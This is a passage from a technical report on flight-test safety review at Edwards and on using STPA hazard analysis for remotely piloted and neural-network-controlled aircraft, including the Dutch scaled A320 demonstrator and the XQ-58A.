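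A board that read the illustrative row closely might first examine how far from the boundary the remote pilot takes over. At 300 knots, a turn with 45 degrees of bank has a radius of about 1.3 nautical miles, so a jet flying straight at the boundary must be turning by the time it is that close. A pilot who takes over at 1.8 miles has half a mile, or six seconds, to gain control and roll into the turn, which is very little over a delayed radio link. If the software turned back at three miles and the pilot intervened at 2.8, the pilot would have about 18 seconds, and the team would lose only some airspace.

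The board might also notice that the automatic turn, which normally keeps the jet on the range, could cause a collision with a chase aircraft on the left. If someone had identified that hazard, it would have its own worksheet. The form has no field that links a safeguard on one sheet to a cause on another, so somebody has to read the sheets together.

For uncrewed aircraft, the board also evaluates what the aircraft will do if it loses its radio link. The team must produce a range safety operational plan, either in the safety plan or as a separate document, and the range usually makes its own risk assessment. An aircraft may not need a flight termination system, which deliberately ends a flight, if its hazard footprint can always stay within the land boundaries of the main Edwards range without endangering people or property there. The jet in the example would probably not qualify for this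 exemption, because its team is testing whether the software keeps it on the range.

Demsher lists 18 kinds of specialist who might join a board, from fire officers to laser safety experts. Range safety staff belong on the board if a test of an uncrewed aircraft establishes or changes the maturity of the command and control systems that keep it flying. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not include a specialist in autonomy or machine learning. The chair can add anyone, so a team testing a learned controller should ask for such a specialist.

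### Shorter forms of review

A review can be done electronically, without a formal meeting. The reviewers read the package in parallel and normally comment within five working days. This suits simpler, lower-risk tests on which nobody expects much disagreement, and the chair can still call a meeting. The technical and safety reviews can also take place together if both fit into one working day.

The lightest form is the negligible-risk review, for activities that are routine or equivalent to routine operations. It requires an independent test safety officer and at least one other independent reviewer, who must all agree that the risk is negligible. The original threshold, from 2014, was an expected loss of $600, based on a 1 in 100 chance of a $60,000 loss. The category now also includes some outcomes that are worse but less likely, though no catastrophic ones, however improbable. A team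 also cannot use this review to fly an aircraft beyond the conditions already cleared if the wing is accepting the risk to that aircraft.

### Who approves the test, and when

The approving official's rank depends on the board's rating.

| Overall risk | Approving official at Edwards |
|---|---|
| Low, including negligible | Squadron commander or equivalent |
| Medium | Group commander or equivalent |
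| High | Test centre commander, who delegated this authority to the wing commander in August 2024 |

The official can ask for a briefing, impose conditions, refuse or pass the decision upwards. A package can also contain tests at different risk levels, each with its own approval. For example, the jet's turns at an imaginary boundary might be low risk, while its flights towards the real boundary might be medium risk. The squadron commander could then approve the turns, but the flights towards the real boundary would need the group commander's approval.

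Demsher gives an ideal timetable, counted in calendar days before the first test.

| Days before test | Formal board | Electronic review |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Team requests a review | Team requests a review |
| 33 | Reviewers receive the package | Reviewers receive the package |
| 28 | Board meets | Team has all the comments |
| 20–21 | Board closes its questions and signs | Reviewers agree and sign |
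| 17–19 | Official receives the package | Official receives the package |
| 14–3 | Official approves | Official approves |

Large or complex tests need more time. Even the ideal timetable is awkward for autonomy software that changes weekly, because developers could produce five or six versions between the request and the flight. The package should therefore identify the version under review and the changes that would require further review. Demsher already asks for something similar when a contractor supplies the aircraft's operating limits, which also tend to change during a test programme.

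### The airworthiness papers that reviewers expect

The main airworthiness document for the board is the system safety risk assessment, which describes a hazard in the design and rates its risk. The U.S. Air Force has also called it an airworthiness risk assessment. The team should also supply the documentation for any temporary modifications, such as test instruments, and may attach the flight release and operating limits. If an assessment is unfinished when the board meets, the board treats it as an unknown.

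Reviewers cannot simply copy the ratings across. Other organisations may attach different numbers to the same words, and some rate a hazard before applying safeguards. The design assessment also covers the aircraft's whole life, while the board considers only a few flights. Demsher notes that a high fatigue risk may hardly matter if the test falls within the airframe's first few hours. But a known weakness in an ejection seat matters a great deal if the test plan relies on ejection to save the crew.

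The same reasoning applies to a remote pilot's control link. An assessment might accept occasional short interruptions because the autopilot can hold the jet level until the link returns. In the boundary test, an interruption is no more likely but is more dangerous, because holding the jet level for ten seconds could take it off the range.

### Flying the test and closing the package

The team turns the approved plan into test cards, which give the steps for each test point. At Edwards, the risk level also determines which commander approves the cards. Before each flight, the team briefs the relevant hazards, the safeguards and the conditions for continuing or stopping. The team may change the order of the cards only if this does not affect safety or the planned build-up. For example, if cloud covered the middle of the range, the jet's team could not fly towards the real boundary first without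 amending the safety plan.

An unexpected event puts the affected test points on hold, and significant changes to the package need new approval. The Air Force Test Center also reminds everyone involved that review and approval alone do not make a test safe, and that they should keep looking for hazards the review missed.

When testing ends, the team records its lessons and the safety office archives the package. The next safety lead will probably start from these worksheets. A note that the remote pilot needed nine seconds to take over would help that person more than another judgment that a hazard's probability is "remote".

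### When a contractor owns the aircraft

By default, the wing is responsible for the whole test if one of its units is in charge of carrying it out, but the parties can agree otherwise. In one of Demsher's examples, a contractor owns and operates everything under test, and the government programme office makes the contractor responsible for risk to the contractor's own property during the first phase. The test centre then assesses and accepts only the risk to its own people, aircraft, equipment and facilities. The wing commander remains responsible for risks to the public in the airspace and on the ranges that the wing controls.

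Suppose the contractor's jet costs $6 million and has a one in ten chance of crashing into an empty part of the range. If the crash would not endanger anyone or damage government property, the test centre's share of the risk could be very small. Demsher says such a test may be a good candidate for a negligible-risk review. The word "negligible" on the form would then describe the risk to the test centre, and a reader could infer almost nothing from it about the risk to the jet.

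The division is less clear when government staff help run the test. In another example, contractor and test centre engineers share a control room, monitor the safety measurements and clear the aircraft from one test point to the next. The contractor still bears the risk to its aircraft, but a government engineer's mistake could contribute to a crash. Demsher considers this arrangement too complex and risky for a negligible-risk review. The approving official decides which test points government staff may take part in, and the contractor bears all the risk for the others.

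If the test wing only participates while a contractor flies a new aircraft to higher speeds or loads, the safety plan may need only one worksheet. That worksheet covers the hazard of a collision with the test centre's people or property, or with uninvolved parties. Loss of control, structural failure and engine trouble are treated as causes of that collision. The worksheet lists only the safeguards that directly protect the test centre's assets, and the organisation running the test is responsible for those that protect the aircraft. The board would typically consist of a chair, an operations reviewer and range safety staff, without the engineers who normally examine the aircraft's handling or structure.

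### Who examines the whole system

Dividing the work this way makes sense because the contractor knows its aircraft best and pays for it if it crashes, and government engineers have other tests to review. But a hazard of an autonomous aircraft can involve both the contractor's property and the government's. The contractor's software documents may be the only record that the jet always turns left, while the position of a government chase aircraft appears only in the wing's plan. The wing's worksheet would list a collision with the chase aircraft, but the wing's reviewers might not know enough about the software to include the left turn as a cause.

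Several organisations could make the connection. The contractor is one, although Demsher generally advises against using prime contractors as independent reviewers because of their financial interest. The airworthiness engineers might too, since an aircraft can still fall within their remit when a contractor owns it. The USAF's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017), a bulletin since replaced, applied even to programmes that contracted for aircraft or bought their services. But those engineers may never see the chase plan. The lead test organisation must ensure that independent technical and safety reviews take place, but the programme office can limit that organisation's oversight.

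Some organisations combine more of this work. NASA's *Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review* makes one board at a NASA centre responsible for both subjects, even when the centre's staff work with equipment that NASA does not own. A single board can still miss the left turn, but the same people are supposed to consider both the aircraft and the flight.

At Edwards, the nearest equivalent is a joint safety review, in which reviewers from both organisations examine the test together but each organisation makes its own risk assessment. Demsher recommends considering one whenever another organisation has its own review, ideally with a single safety plan for the whole test. A customer can also ask the wing to review more than its own share. Neither step is compulsory, so every organisation can complete its part properly without anyone examining how the parts work together. The programme office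 is probably best placed to prevent this, because it decides how to divide the risk. It could name someone to check the hazards that cross the division before it asks anyone to approve the flight.

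## How to analyse a planned test with STPA

To check for hazards that cross between organisations, analysts need a single diagram of the test showing the aircraft, its software, the remote crew and any chase aircraft. With STPA, they draw this diagram and then use it to identify what could go wrong. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains its four steps.

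The method treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a computer, gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses each command using its model of the situation, called a process model. If the model is wrong, a sensible command can be dangerous. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999, even though its legs, sensors and software all worked as specified. As the legs unfolded during the descent, they vibrated enough to set off the touchdown sensors, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

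A small Dutch project shows how a test team might apply STPA. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test* (McCafferty and Bumgardner, 2024) analyses a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320. The model reused most of the parts of an earlier version but had six electric propellers instead of two jet engines. Its remote pilot works in a ground station designed for four people, with a stick, a throttle and a view from a camera on the tail. The aircraft also has an autopilot and a guidance computer that can fly test manoeuvres, so control can pass between people and software.

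### Step 1: Name the losses and hazards

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. The Dutch team chose four:

1. Death or injury
2. Loss of the aircraft, or damage to it
3. Loss of infrastructure, or damage to it
4. Loss of the mission or its data

A traditional test hazard worksheet would put these under "effects". McCafferty and Bumgardner prefer to start with them so that the team doesn't use the analysis to justify a plan it has already written. Including lost data makes sense because a test flight that brings back no data has exposed people to risk for nothing and may have to be repeated.

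The next step is to identify the hazards. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) limits these to states that the designers can control and that would, in worst-case surroundings, lead to a loss. Flying too close to a thunderstorm could be a hazard in this sense, but the thunderstorm itself is not. The Dutch team started with five hazards and added two more in later rounds.

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
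|---|---|
| 1. Loss of controlled flight | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2. Fire on the aircraft | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3. Loss of structural integrity | 2, 4 |
| 4. Limited aircraft performance | 2, 4 |
| 5. Aircraft too close to something, or across a boundary | On the ground: 1, 2, 3. In flight: 2, 3, 4 |
| 6. Failure to collect data | 4 |
| 7. People exposed to high electrical power, radio-frequency radiation or moving propellers | 1 |

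If a hazard does not lead to any listed loss, either it is not a hazard or the team has missed a loss. Reviewers can also question the links between hazards and losses. For example, the Dutch team did not link structural failure to injury, although pieces of a broken aircraft could fall on someone. The team may have relied on the first hazard to cover this, since an aircraft that breaks up also leaves controlled flight.

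Finally, the team rewords each hazard as a constraint, such as "Aircraft must remain in controlled flight". It should not choose solutions yet.

### Step 2: Draw who controls what

The team then draws a control structure, a diagram with the controllers that have the most authority at the top and the aircraft at the bottom. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback.

For a flight test, the diagram should include the people running the test. Thomas's diagram for an autonomous car puts programme managers, test planners, engineers and safety drivers above the car and marks where someone makes a go/no-go decision. A similar diagram for the hypothetical uncrewed jet would include the test director, the control room engineer, the range safety officer and the chase pilot. Adding the chase aircraft would show that there is no arrow carrying its position to the jet's boundary software,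 so the software's rule of always turning left may be more dangerous than it first appears.

It is best to start the control structure with a few boxes and add detail only where the analysis needs it. The Dutch team instead started from the system block diagram, which shows how the parts connect, and its first control structure looked much the same. Marking the commands and feedback on each connection did not help. The team made progress only when it asked the design engineers what each part was for. For instance, it had assumed that the "Datalink Management Unit" was a controller. The unit was an ethernet switch, which only passes messages along, so the team could leave it out. Later versions still alternated between too much detail and too little.

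The team limited its analysis to commands from the ground station and ground crew to the aircraft, and the crew's dealings with air traffic control and the airport tower. It left out commands between the aircraft's own computers because the design was fixed, engineers had already analysed component failures, and time and money were short. Leaving them out was reasonable for an aircraft made largely of parts that had already flown. A team testing new autonomy should include them, because it most needs to understand the commands from the autonomy to the autopilot.

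The last task in this step is to list the commands, which STPA calls control actions. Each should have one clear meaning. "Pedal input" is a poor entry because pressing a pedal might steer the nosewheel, apply a brake or move the rudder. The Dutch team analysed 33 control actions.

### Step 3: Find the unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The team considers each command in four ways, which the table shows for a remote pilot taking over the hypothetical jet as it flies towards the range boundary at 300 knots. At that speed, the jet needs about 1.3 nautical miles to turn.

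| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The remote pilot does not take over when the software has failed to turn the jet |
| Given when unsafe | The remote pilot takes over when the control link is too slow for manual flying |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The remote pilot takes over after the jet has come within 1.3 miles of the boundary |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The remote pilot stops the turn before the jet is heading back into the range |

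Each full entry names the controller, the category, the command, the context and the hazard. In entry 14 of the Dutch analysis, the ground station raises the flaps during low-speed operations, which leads to loss of controlled flight. Flaps are panels on the back of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. Raising them increases the stall speed, the speed below which the wing can no longer hold the aircraft up. If the aircraft is flying below the new stall speed, it may drop out of control.

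Raising the flaps is an ordinary command, and entry 12 covers the danger of *not* raising them during the climb after take-off. Considering both a command and its omission is especially useful for takeovers. The Dutch team listed failing to switch off an automatic mode that was approaching a hazardous condition, switching the autopilot off when the pilot was not ready to fly, and switching it off when it was safely collecting data. A rule to take over whenever in doubt would help with the first problem but could make the other two more common.

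The team identified 73 unsafe control actions from the 33 control actions. Some fitted more than one category. For instance, lowering the landing gear too late has much the same result as not lowering it, so the team treated it as "not given". McCafferty and Bumgardner sensibly advise against spending long on choosing a category if the choice would not change the safeguard.

The team's rule for removing unsafe control actions from the list is more questionable. It excluded any that depended on several failures or on an earlier unsafe control action. One excluded action was putting the guidance computer in control without having powered it on, which required mistakes in both the start-up and the handover, poor communication, and a pilot with hands off the controls. The rule kept the list manageable and tied each safeguard to one controller, but handovers between a remote pilot and new autonomy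 can go wrong because two controllers err in turn. A team testing such an aircraft should keep these combinations, perhaps on a separate list.

### Step 4: Explain how each one could happen

A loss scenario explains why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. In the Dutch team's scenario for the flaps, the aircraft is flying more slowly than the pilot realises. The team then listed what could be wrong with the feedback. The pilot's display might show the airspeed or flap position incorrectly, or not at all. Even a speed indicator that works correctly might have no markings for the stall speed or the speeds at which the flaps can safely move.

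Missing information of this kind contributed to the crash of American Airlines Flight 191, which Thomas (2020) uses as an example in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*. The aircraft, a DC-10, lost its left engine on take-off, and the damage let the slats on the left wing retract. Slats are panels on the front of a wing that help it fly slowly, and without them the left wing's stall speed rose from 124 to 159 knots. A cockpit indicator wrongly showed the slats extended, and the captain's stall warning had lost power with the engine. The pilot followed the standard procedure for a failed engine and slowed to 153 knots. The left wing stalled, and the aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing all 271 people on board.

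*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives a more formal way to search for scenarios, based on where in the control loop the problem starts. The hypothetical examples below apply this method to the flaps.

| Where the trouble starts | How the flaps could rise at low speed |
|---|---|
| Controller | The display correctly shows a low speed, but the pilot raises the flaps because the test card says to |
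| Feedback | The display shows too high a speed, so the pilot thinks raising the flaps is safe |
| Path of the command | The pilot gives no such command at low speed, but an earlier one, delayed in the radio link, arrives after the aircraft has slowed |
| Aircraft | No command arrives, but a worn actuator lets the flaps retract |

For each row, the team should look for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. Thomas suggests asking specialists, who answered such questions in under 15 minutes on one real project. The Dutch team considered only scenarios in which a controller gives an unsafe command, so it covered just the first two rows. The third row matters for any remotely piloted aircraft, because a command that was right when the pilot sent it can be wrong when it arrives.

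A useful shorter check is to ask whether a person who is supposed to take over from software has what every controller needs. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists these needs as a suitable goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state and a model of how it behaves. The Dutch analysis found a gap in what the remote pilot could observe. An indicator showed whether the guidance computer was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it was in control. If the computer failed and control returned to the pilot, the pilot might not notice and might let the aircraft drift towards a boundary.

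### Turn the scenarios into safeguards and test points

The team can reword an unsafe control action as a rule, such as "The remote pilot shall not raise the flaps below the flaps-up stall speed". This rule does not help a pilot who thinks the aircraft is flying faster than it is, so the team also needs safeguards for the causes it found in step 4.

The Dutch team wrote three requirements for the flaps. The pilot and test team must know the stall speed. The crew must check airspeed and altitude against a second display during critical phases of flight. The pilot must also say each control action aloud before carrying it out, which gives someone else a chance to object.

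All three depend on people, and the second works only if the two displays do not share a faulty airspeed measurement. They were understandable choices because the design was largely fixed. The team could still make small changes to instruments and operator displays, and adding a stall-speed marking to the speed indicator would have been a good one. A team that starts earlier could ask for software that prevents the flaps from being raised below a safe speed.

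Such a lockout is also a controller, so it needs to go through steps 3 and 4 too. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software prevented pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. When the aircraft landed on a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water and the software did not detect the landing, so the pilots could not use reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Similarly, a flap lockout with a faulty speed reading could keep the flaps down when the aircraft needed to climb.

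McCafferty and Bumgardner sorted the team's responses into five categories. The first four examples below come from their analysis, and the last is hypothetical.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Design request | Play a tone when control returns from the guidance computer to the pilot |
| Training | Practise using the emergency parachute command in the simulator |
| Checklist item | Check the flap position before landing; do not fly without a working tail camera |
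| General procedure | Brief the whole ground station crew on the test conditions before the flight |
| Functional check | At a safe altitude, compare the displayed airspeed with an independent measurement |

The team treated functional checks as possible test points and took them off the list of safeguards. This distinction is helpful because the team can only assume that an untested safeguard works. If the flap procedure relies on the displayed airspeed, the team should check that reading before flying slowly enough for an error to matter.

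Each checklist item should also include the number of the unsafe control action it addresses. Otherwise, someone who later shortens the checklist may delete an item without knowing what it prevents.

### How two reasonable decisions can use up the fuel

The flap example mostly concerns one pilot and one display. A hypothetical landing shows what can happen when the software and a remote operator act on different information.

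The jet is returning from a test under autonomous control. Its software aborts a landing if the camera detects a vehicle by the runway. A maintenance truck is parked just outside the runway edge, where airfield rules allow it. The camera detects the truck, so the software aborts the landing with 14 minutes of fuel left. The operator's screen shows that the landing was aborted but gives no reason. The tower confirms that the runway is clear, so the operator assumes the problem was momentary and orders another approach.

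Each circuit takes five minutes, and the nearest alternative runway is eight minutes away. The truck has not moved, so the software aborts the second landing with nine minutes of fuel left. The jet could still just reach the other runway, but the operator hears again that the runway is clear and tries once more. After the third abort, the jet has four minutes of fuel, which is not enough to fly another circuit or reach the other runway.

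No component has failed. The software is avoiding an apparent collision, and the operator is relying on the tower, which is right about the runway. The software's designers may have left fuel planning to the operator, while the operator assumes the software would never abort a landing without enough fuel for another attempt.

An analyst using STPA would record at least two unsafe control actions here. The software aborts a landing when the jet has too little fuel for another approach, and the operator orders another approach when the jet needs its remaining fuel to reach the other runway. In step 4, the analyst would find that the operator does not know why the software aborted and that the software has no access to the tower's information.

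Stopping the software from aborting when fuel is low could cause a collision if the truck really were on the runway. By the third approach there may be no safe command left, so the safeguard has to work before then. The screen could show the reason for an abort and the time left to divert. A test procedure could also require the operator to divert after the first abort unless someone has found and removed the cause. The team could try both safeguards in a simulator, with a truck parked beside the runway and an operator who does not know it is there.

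An analyst applying the Dutch team's rule for removing entries might have missed this hazard. The software's last abort is dangerous only because the operator has already used fuel on repeated approaches, so the analyst could have removed it for depending on another unsafe control action.

### What the analysis cost

McCafferty and Bumgardner estimate that they needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable applying STPA. The full process took them significantly longer than a traditional test hazard analysis, although they expect later analyses to go much faster. Thomas, who teaches the method, recommends about 40 hours of hands-on training for people who will use it on a real system. He also suggests that an STPA expert guide the core team, which does most of the work and calls on other specialists when needed.

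Leveson and Thomas, by contrast, report that STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods. The two accounts can both be true, because Leveson and Thomas compared STPA with methods such as fault trees and failure modes analysis, which can be very laborious, while the Dutch comparison was with a test team's worksheet. A test safety lead choosing between STPA and the worksheet should expect STPA to take longer.

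The team spent some of the time finding out how the aircraft worked. In one discussion, every team member insisted that a command to roll the aircraft did not move the flaps. After the team consulted the documentation, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the code did contain a roll command that moved the flaps, but it was disabled. McCafferty and Bumgardner warn that if a team cannot settle an important disagreement from documents, it may have to inspect the code or test individual parts. A team working with a neural network should allow more time for such tests.

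These discussions were also one of the main benefits, because they corrected several people's assumptions and gave the team a shared understanding of the aircraft. McCafferty and Bumgardner recommend involving as many testers and designers as possible, because someone who only reads the finished tables misses much of this benefit.

The scope also kept changing. Partway through, the team realised that STPA could cover component failures too, but decided not to repeat work that engineers had already done. It did add ground and laboratory tests to the scope after finding that it had not fully covered the hazards to ground crew.

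The team could not use STPA to determine whether it had chosen the right batteries. The hazard "Aircraft performance is limited" led to a useful discussion of battery capacity and the demands of the planned flights, but someone still had to calculate how much power the motors would need and for how long, and then test whether the batteries could supply it.

### Why STPA leaves out probability

Analysts do not estimate how likely a scenario is in any of the four steps. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts can calculate a probability only if they can treat the events as random and describe them statistically, and that software and human decisions do not meet this condition. The Mars lander's engine shutdown was not random, because the software would have shut down the engines whenever it received the same signals in the same state.

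They also distrust some numerical estimates for hardware. In one example, a manufacturer determined that cells in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. This is a good reason to check the assumptions behind an estimate, but a weaker reason to give up estimates for parts with long and relevant service records.

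McCafferty and Bumgardner argue, more practically, that without probabilities their team had to take every unsafe control action seriously. Nobody could dismiss an action by saying the pilot would never do it, so the team asked when the pilot might. An apparently foolish action often made sense once someone imagined a misleading display.

This is a strong argument for leaving probability out of the search, but it is much less convincing for the decision to fly. An official with 73 unsafe control actions and no ratings can use the links to losses to separate possible deaths from lost data, but cannot tell which of two potentially fatal scenarios should get the last week of simulator time. The official also has little basis for comparing the remaining risk with the value of the test, or with the risk of another test. A thorough analysis may make an aircraft look more dangerous than a careless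 analysis would, because its list is longer. The official will have to judge likelihood anyway, and that judgment is harder to challenge without a written rating.

### Adding a risk rating afterwards

STPA does not strictly forbid ratings, so a team can complete the search and then rate the results. A team that needs approval through a process like the one at Edwards can transfer its results to the usual worksheet.

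| STPA result | Worksheet field |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Hazard |
| Unsafe control actions and their scenarios | Causes |
| Losses | Effects |
| Safeguards that prevent the hazard | Controls |
| Safeguards that act after the hazard has occurred | Corrective actions |
| No equivalent | Severity, probability and overall risk |

The team should start from the losses when rating severity. For probability, the team and its reviewers should judge the whole hazard and record which scenarios worry them most. Rating each scenario separately can be misleading, because many individually unlikely causes can add up to a fairly likely hazard. For example, if 20 independent scenarios could each cause loss of control once in 1,000 flights, the chance of losing control on a given flight is about 1 in 50. Few real scenarios come with such figures, but their probabilities can still add up in the same way.

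As with design hazards, the team should label which grades are based on failure data and which on judgment. In the landing example, a grade of "remote" would be hard to defend if the only safeguard were an instruction to watch the fuel. The grade would be more credible if the screen showed the latest time to divert and several operators had diverted in time during simulator trials. The team should also keep the scenarios it rates as improbable, along with their safeguards, since the rating may depend on those safeguards.

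## What the analysis found on a neural-network-controlled aircraft and in other trials

The XQ-58A was harder to analyze with STPA than the Dutch team's model aircraft because neural networks would fly it. Bowers and Thomas first described the work in *Safety Implications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which won a best-paper award from the Society of Flight Test Engineers, and then in slides the next year. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, so the case gives some idea of what they can miss.

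The three-hour flight took place on 25 July 2023 at the Eglin range in Florida, according to an Air Force Research Laboratory release carried by DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. The analysts had to consider flight in both civil and restricted airspace, with at least one crewed chase aircraft nearby. Control could pass between a remote pilot, a conventional autopilot and the learned agent during a single flight.

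### Three layers of protection

Bowers and Thomas describe how the team used protections in the aircraft, the autonomy software and the test procedures instead of relying on the agent to behave well.

| Layer | Protections |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Command limiters reduce any command from the agent that is too large. An automatic cut-off disables the agent if the aircraft exceeds its speed or altitude limits |
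| Autonomy software | Engineers trained the agents in simulation to stay within the limits. The agent also disables itself if the aircraft exceeds them |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and must do so if the aircraft exceeds a limit. The team discusses possible unsafe behaviour before the flight |

These protections look strong against a simple dive through the minimum altitude, because the agent's training, its own cut-off, the aircraft's cut-off and the remote pilot would all have to fail. But most of them enforce limits, so they may do nothing about a danger that arises while the aircraft is within those limits. A wrong airspeed reading in the aircraft's flight computer might also defeat both automatic cut-offs at once, because the agent received the aircraft's state from that computer.

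### Eleven days with a black box

The analysis took 11 days over three sessions. The team spent four days on training in the method and analysing the aircraft alone, then five days on more training and analysing the aircraft with the agent. In the final two days, the team examined the agent's role in more detail. An unknown share of the first nine days went on training.

The team treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protections around it could handle whatever it did. This was sensible because the testers could not retrain the agent, and they could not have predicted its behavior in real flight from a good record in simulation. The assumption also meant that no one could dismiss a dangerous command just because the agent had never given it.

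However, an analysis that treats the agent as able to do anything cannot help determine which bad behaviour is most likely or explain why the agent would misbehave. The remedies therefore have to come from the aircraft, the displays and the procedures. A developer still training the agent would also want to examine its internal workings.

The team's control structure included a test conductor, a remote pilot, an autonomy operator and the chase pilot, who coordinated by voice. On the aircraft's side, it included the agent, the limiters, the cut-off and a scripted manoeuvre for returning control to the remote pilot. The team drew the safeguards as controllers, which allowed it to ask how each might cause harm.

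### Commands that were acceptable one at a time

The limiters checked the size of each of the agent's commands for roll rate, throttle and pitching acceleration (measured in g), but not whether two individually acceptable commands were dangerous together.

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft can withstand 4 g in a straight pull-up but only 3 g while rolling quickly, because the roll puts extra load on one wing. The limiters allow up to 4 g and 60 degrees of roll per second. If the agent commands both maximums at once, the limiters allow it and the wing may break. The automatic cut-off would not help, because the speed and altitude could be normal, and the remote pilot would have only a fraction of a second to react.

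The limiters also didn't take earlier commands into account. In the same hypothetical aircraft, the agent might command 10 degrees per second to the right, 20 to the left and then 40 to the right. This could happen if the real aircraft responded slightly more slowly than the simulator and the agent kept correcting too hard and too late. Each command is below the limit of 60, so the limiters would let the swings grow. Once the commands reached 60, the limiters would stop them growing further, but the aircraft would keep rocking at the highest permitted rate.

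In both examples the limiters work as designed, so an analysis of component failures would probably miss both. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres as well as oversized commands, and the team created new safeguards for the dangerous combinations.

A developer can also identify such constraints before building the protection. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation. They identified safety constraints for a runtime assurance system that would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a boundary.

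### A cut-off that the team could not safely try out

The aircraft's automatic cut-off had speed and altitude bounds that the team could not easily change. This caused two difficulties.

The first concerns testing the cut-off. Suppose it disables the agent below 5,000 feet, which is also the lowest altitude at which the remote pilot can reliably recover from a dive. To test it, the team has to fly the aircraft down to 5,000 feet, where a failure would leave the pilot no margin for recovery. With an adjustable bound, the team could set the floor at 15,000 feet, fly through it and still have 10,000 feet of margin if the cut-off failed. The imaginary boundary in the middle of the test range, described earlier for the hypothetical jet, uses the same idea.

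The other difficulty is that a test team is rarely allowed to use an aircraft's full capability. It begins with a small range of speeds and altitudes, called the cleared envelope, and expands it as results come in. A cut-off with fixed bounds cannot adjust to these changes. If the team is cleared only up to 300 knots but the cut-off acts at 400, the agent can exceed the cleared speed by 100 knots before the aircraft intervenes. The XQ-58A needed a new protection mechanism for this reason, according to the abstract published by MIT's aerospace department, AeroAstro.

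Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design. Any experienced tester who saw the cut-off early enough would probably have asked how to test it, even without having heard of STPA.

### Confusion over who was flying

The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on. It did not directly show what the agent was doing, and the mode could be on when the agent was not in control.

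The control structure suggests how this could happen. The agent had to request control and the aircraft's flight computer had to grant it, so the mode could be on without the agent having control. The diagram shows a yes-or-no signal for whether the autonomy was in control, but it apparently went to the autonomy operator, so the remote pilot would depend on that operator to notice a change and report it by voice.

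A pilot who wrongly thinks the agent is flying may wait for it to turn away from the chase aircraft, while one who wrongly thinks it is off may make a small correction and be surprised when the aircraft does something else. Bowers and Thomas concluded that such confusion could be catastrophic and recommended an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. The Dutch team found nearly the same fault in its model aircraft. Two cases do not show how common the fault is, but it seems worth checking for on any aircraft that several controllers can fly.

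The scripted manoeuvre for returning control also created risks. It was supposed to level the aircraft, hold its current speed and then hand it to the remote pilot. That may well be harmless in an empty sky, but suppose the agent is turning away from a crewed chase aircraft when the pilot disables it. Levelling the wings stops the turn, perhaps while the two aircraft are still converging, and the remote pilot must wait for the manoeuvre to finish. Holding the current speed is also a poor choice if the aircraft is already flying too slowly. These scenarios are illustrations, but the diagram showed that the manoeuvre's inputs were all measurements of the aircraft itself and included no information about other traffic.

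### What the count of issues can show

The Department of Defense reports in section 5.4.2 of its guidebook that the analysis found 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Those numbers are impressive because the aircraft had already completed its mandatory reviews, but it is easy to read too much into them.

No second team analysed the same test with another method, so it is unclear how many of the same issues a team would have found in 11 days with an ordinary worksheet, or whether it would have found some that the STPA team missed. The count also depends on how analysts divide the issues. They could record the limiters' weakness as one issue, or as separate issues for roll with pull-up, throttle with pull-up and each kind of oscillation. Many of the scenarios might never have occurred, so the count does not measure how many accidents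 the analysis prevented.

The 49 changes are stronger evidence that the team took the issues seriously than that it dealt with them well, since a procedure is usually the least reliable kind of safeguard. Bowers and Thomas themselves found that the aircraft's mechanisms would not prevent every likely problem, and that adding procedures to compensate tended to be "heavy handed". For instance, a rule that keeps the chase aircraft several miles away deals with a confusing handover but also prevents the chase pilot from seeing much.

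The flight showed that the multi-layer safety framework could support a successful mission. But three hours without a particular dangerous event rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per hour. Bowers and Thomas's judgment that the framework was effective but imperfect is therefore easier to defend than the claim, made by an Air Force colonel quoted by DSIAC, that the mission had proved it.

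The approved aircraft had a limiter that checked commands separately, so it would pass a dangerous combination. The test team found this gap before flight. Inspecting the limiter is enough to show the gap, so no comparison group is needed.

### One autonomous wingman, two safety plans

Montes (2016) provides a better comparison in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, an MIT doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson. Montes, an Air Force flight test engineer, wrote a second safety plan for a real project at the Air Force's Test Pilot School.

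In the project, an algorithm flew a wingman in formation with a piloted lead aircraft of the same type. Two pilots aboard the wingman supervised the algorithm, and one of them, the safety pilot, could switch it off by touching the controls. The school's students wrote a traditional safety plan for the actual test. Montes read the technical plan and the project description, then wrote a plan based on STPA, and did not read the students' safeguards until that plan was finished. Both Montes and the students could consult safety plans from older, similar projects.

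| | Students' traditional plan | Montes's STPA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1: mid-air collision | 4: flying too close to another aircraft or to terrain, losing controlled flight, leaving the test area |
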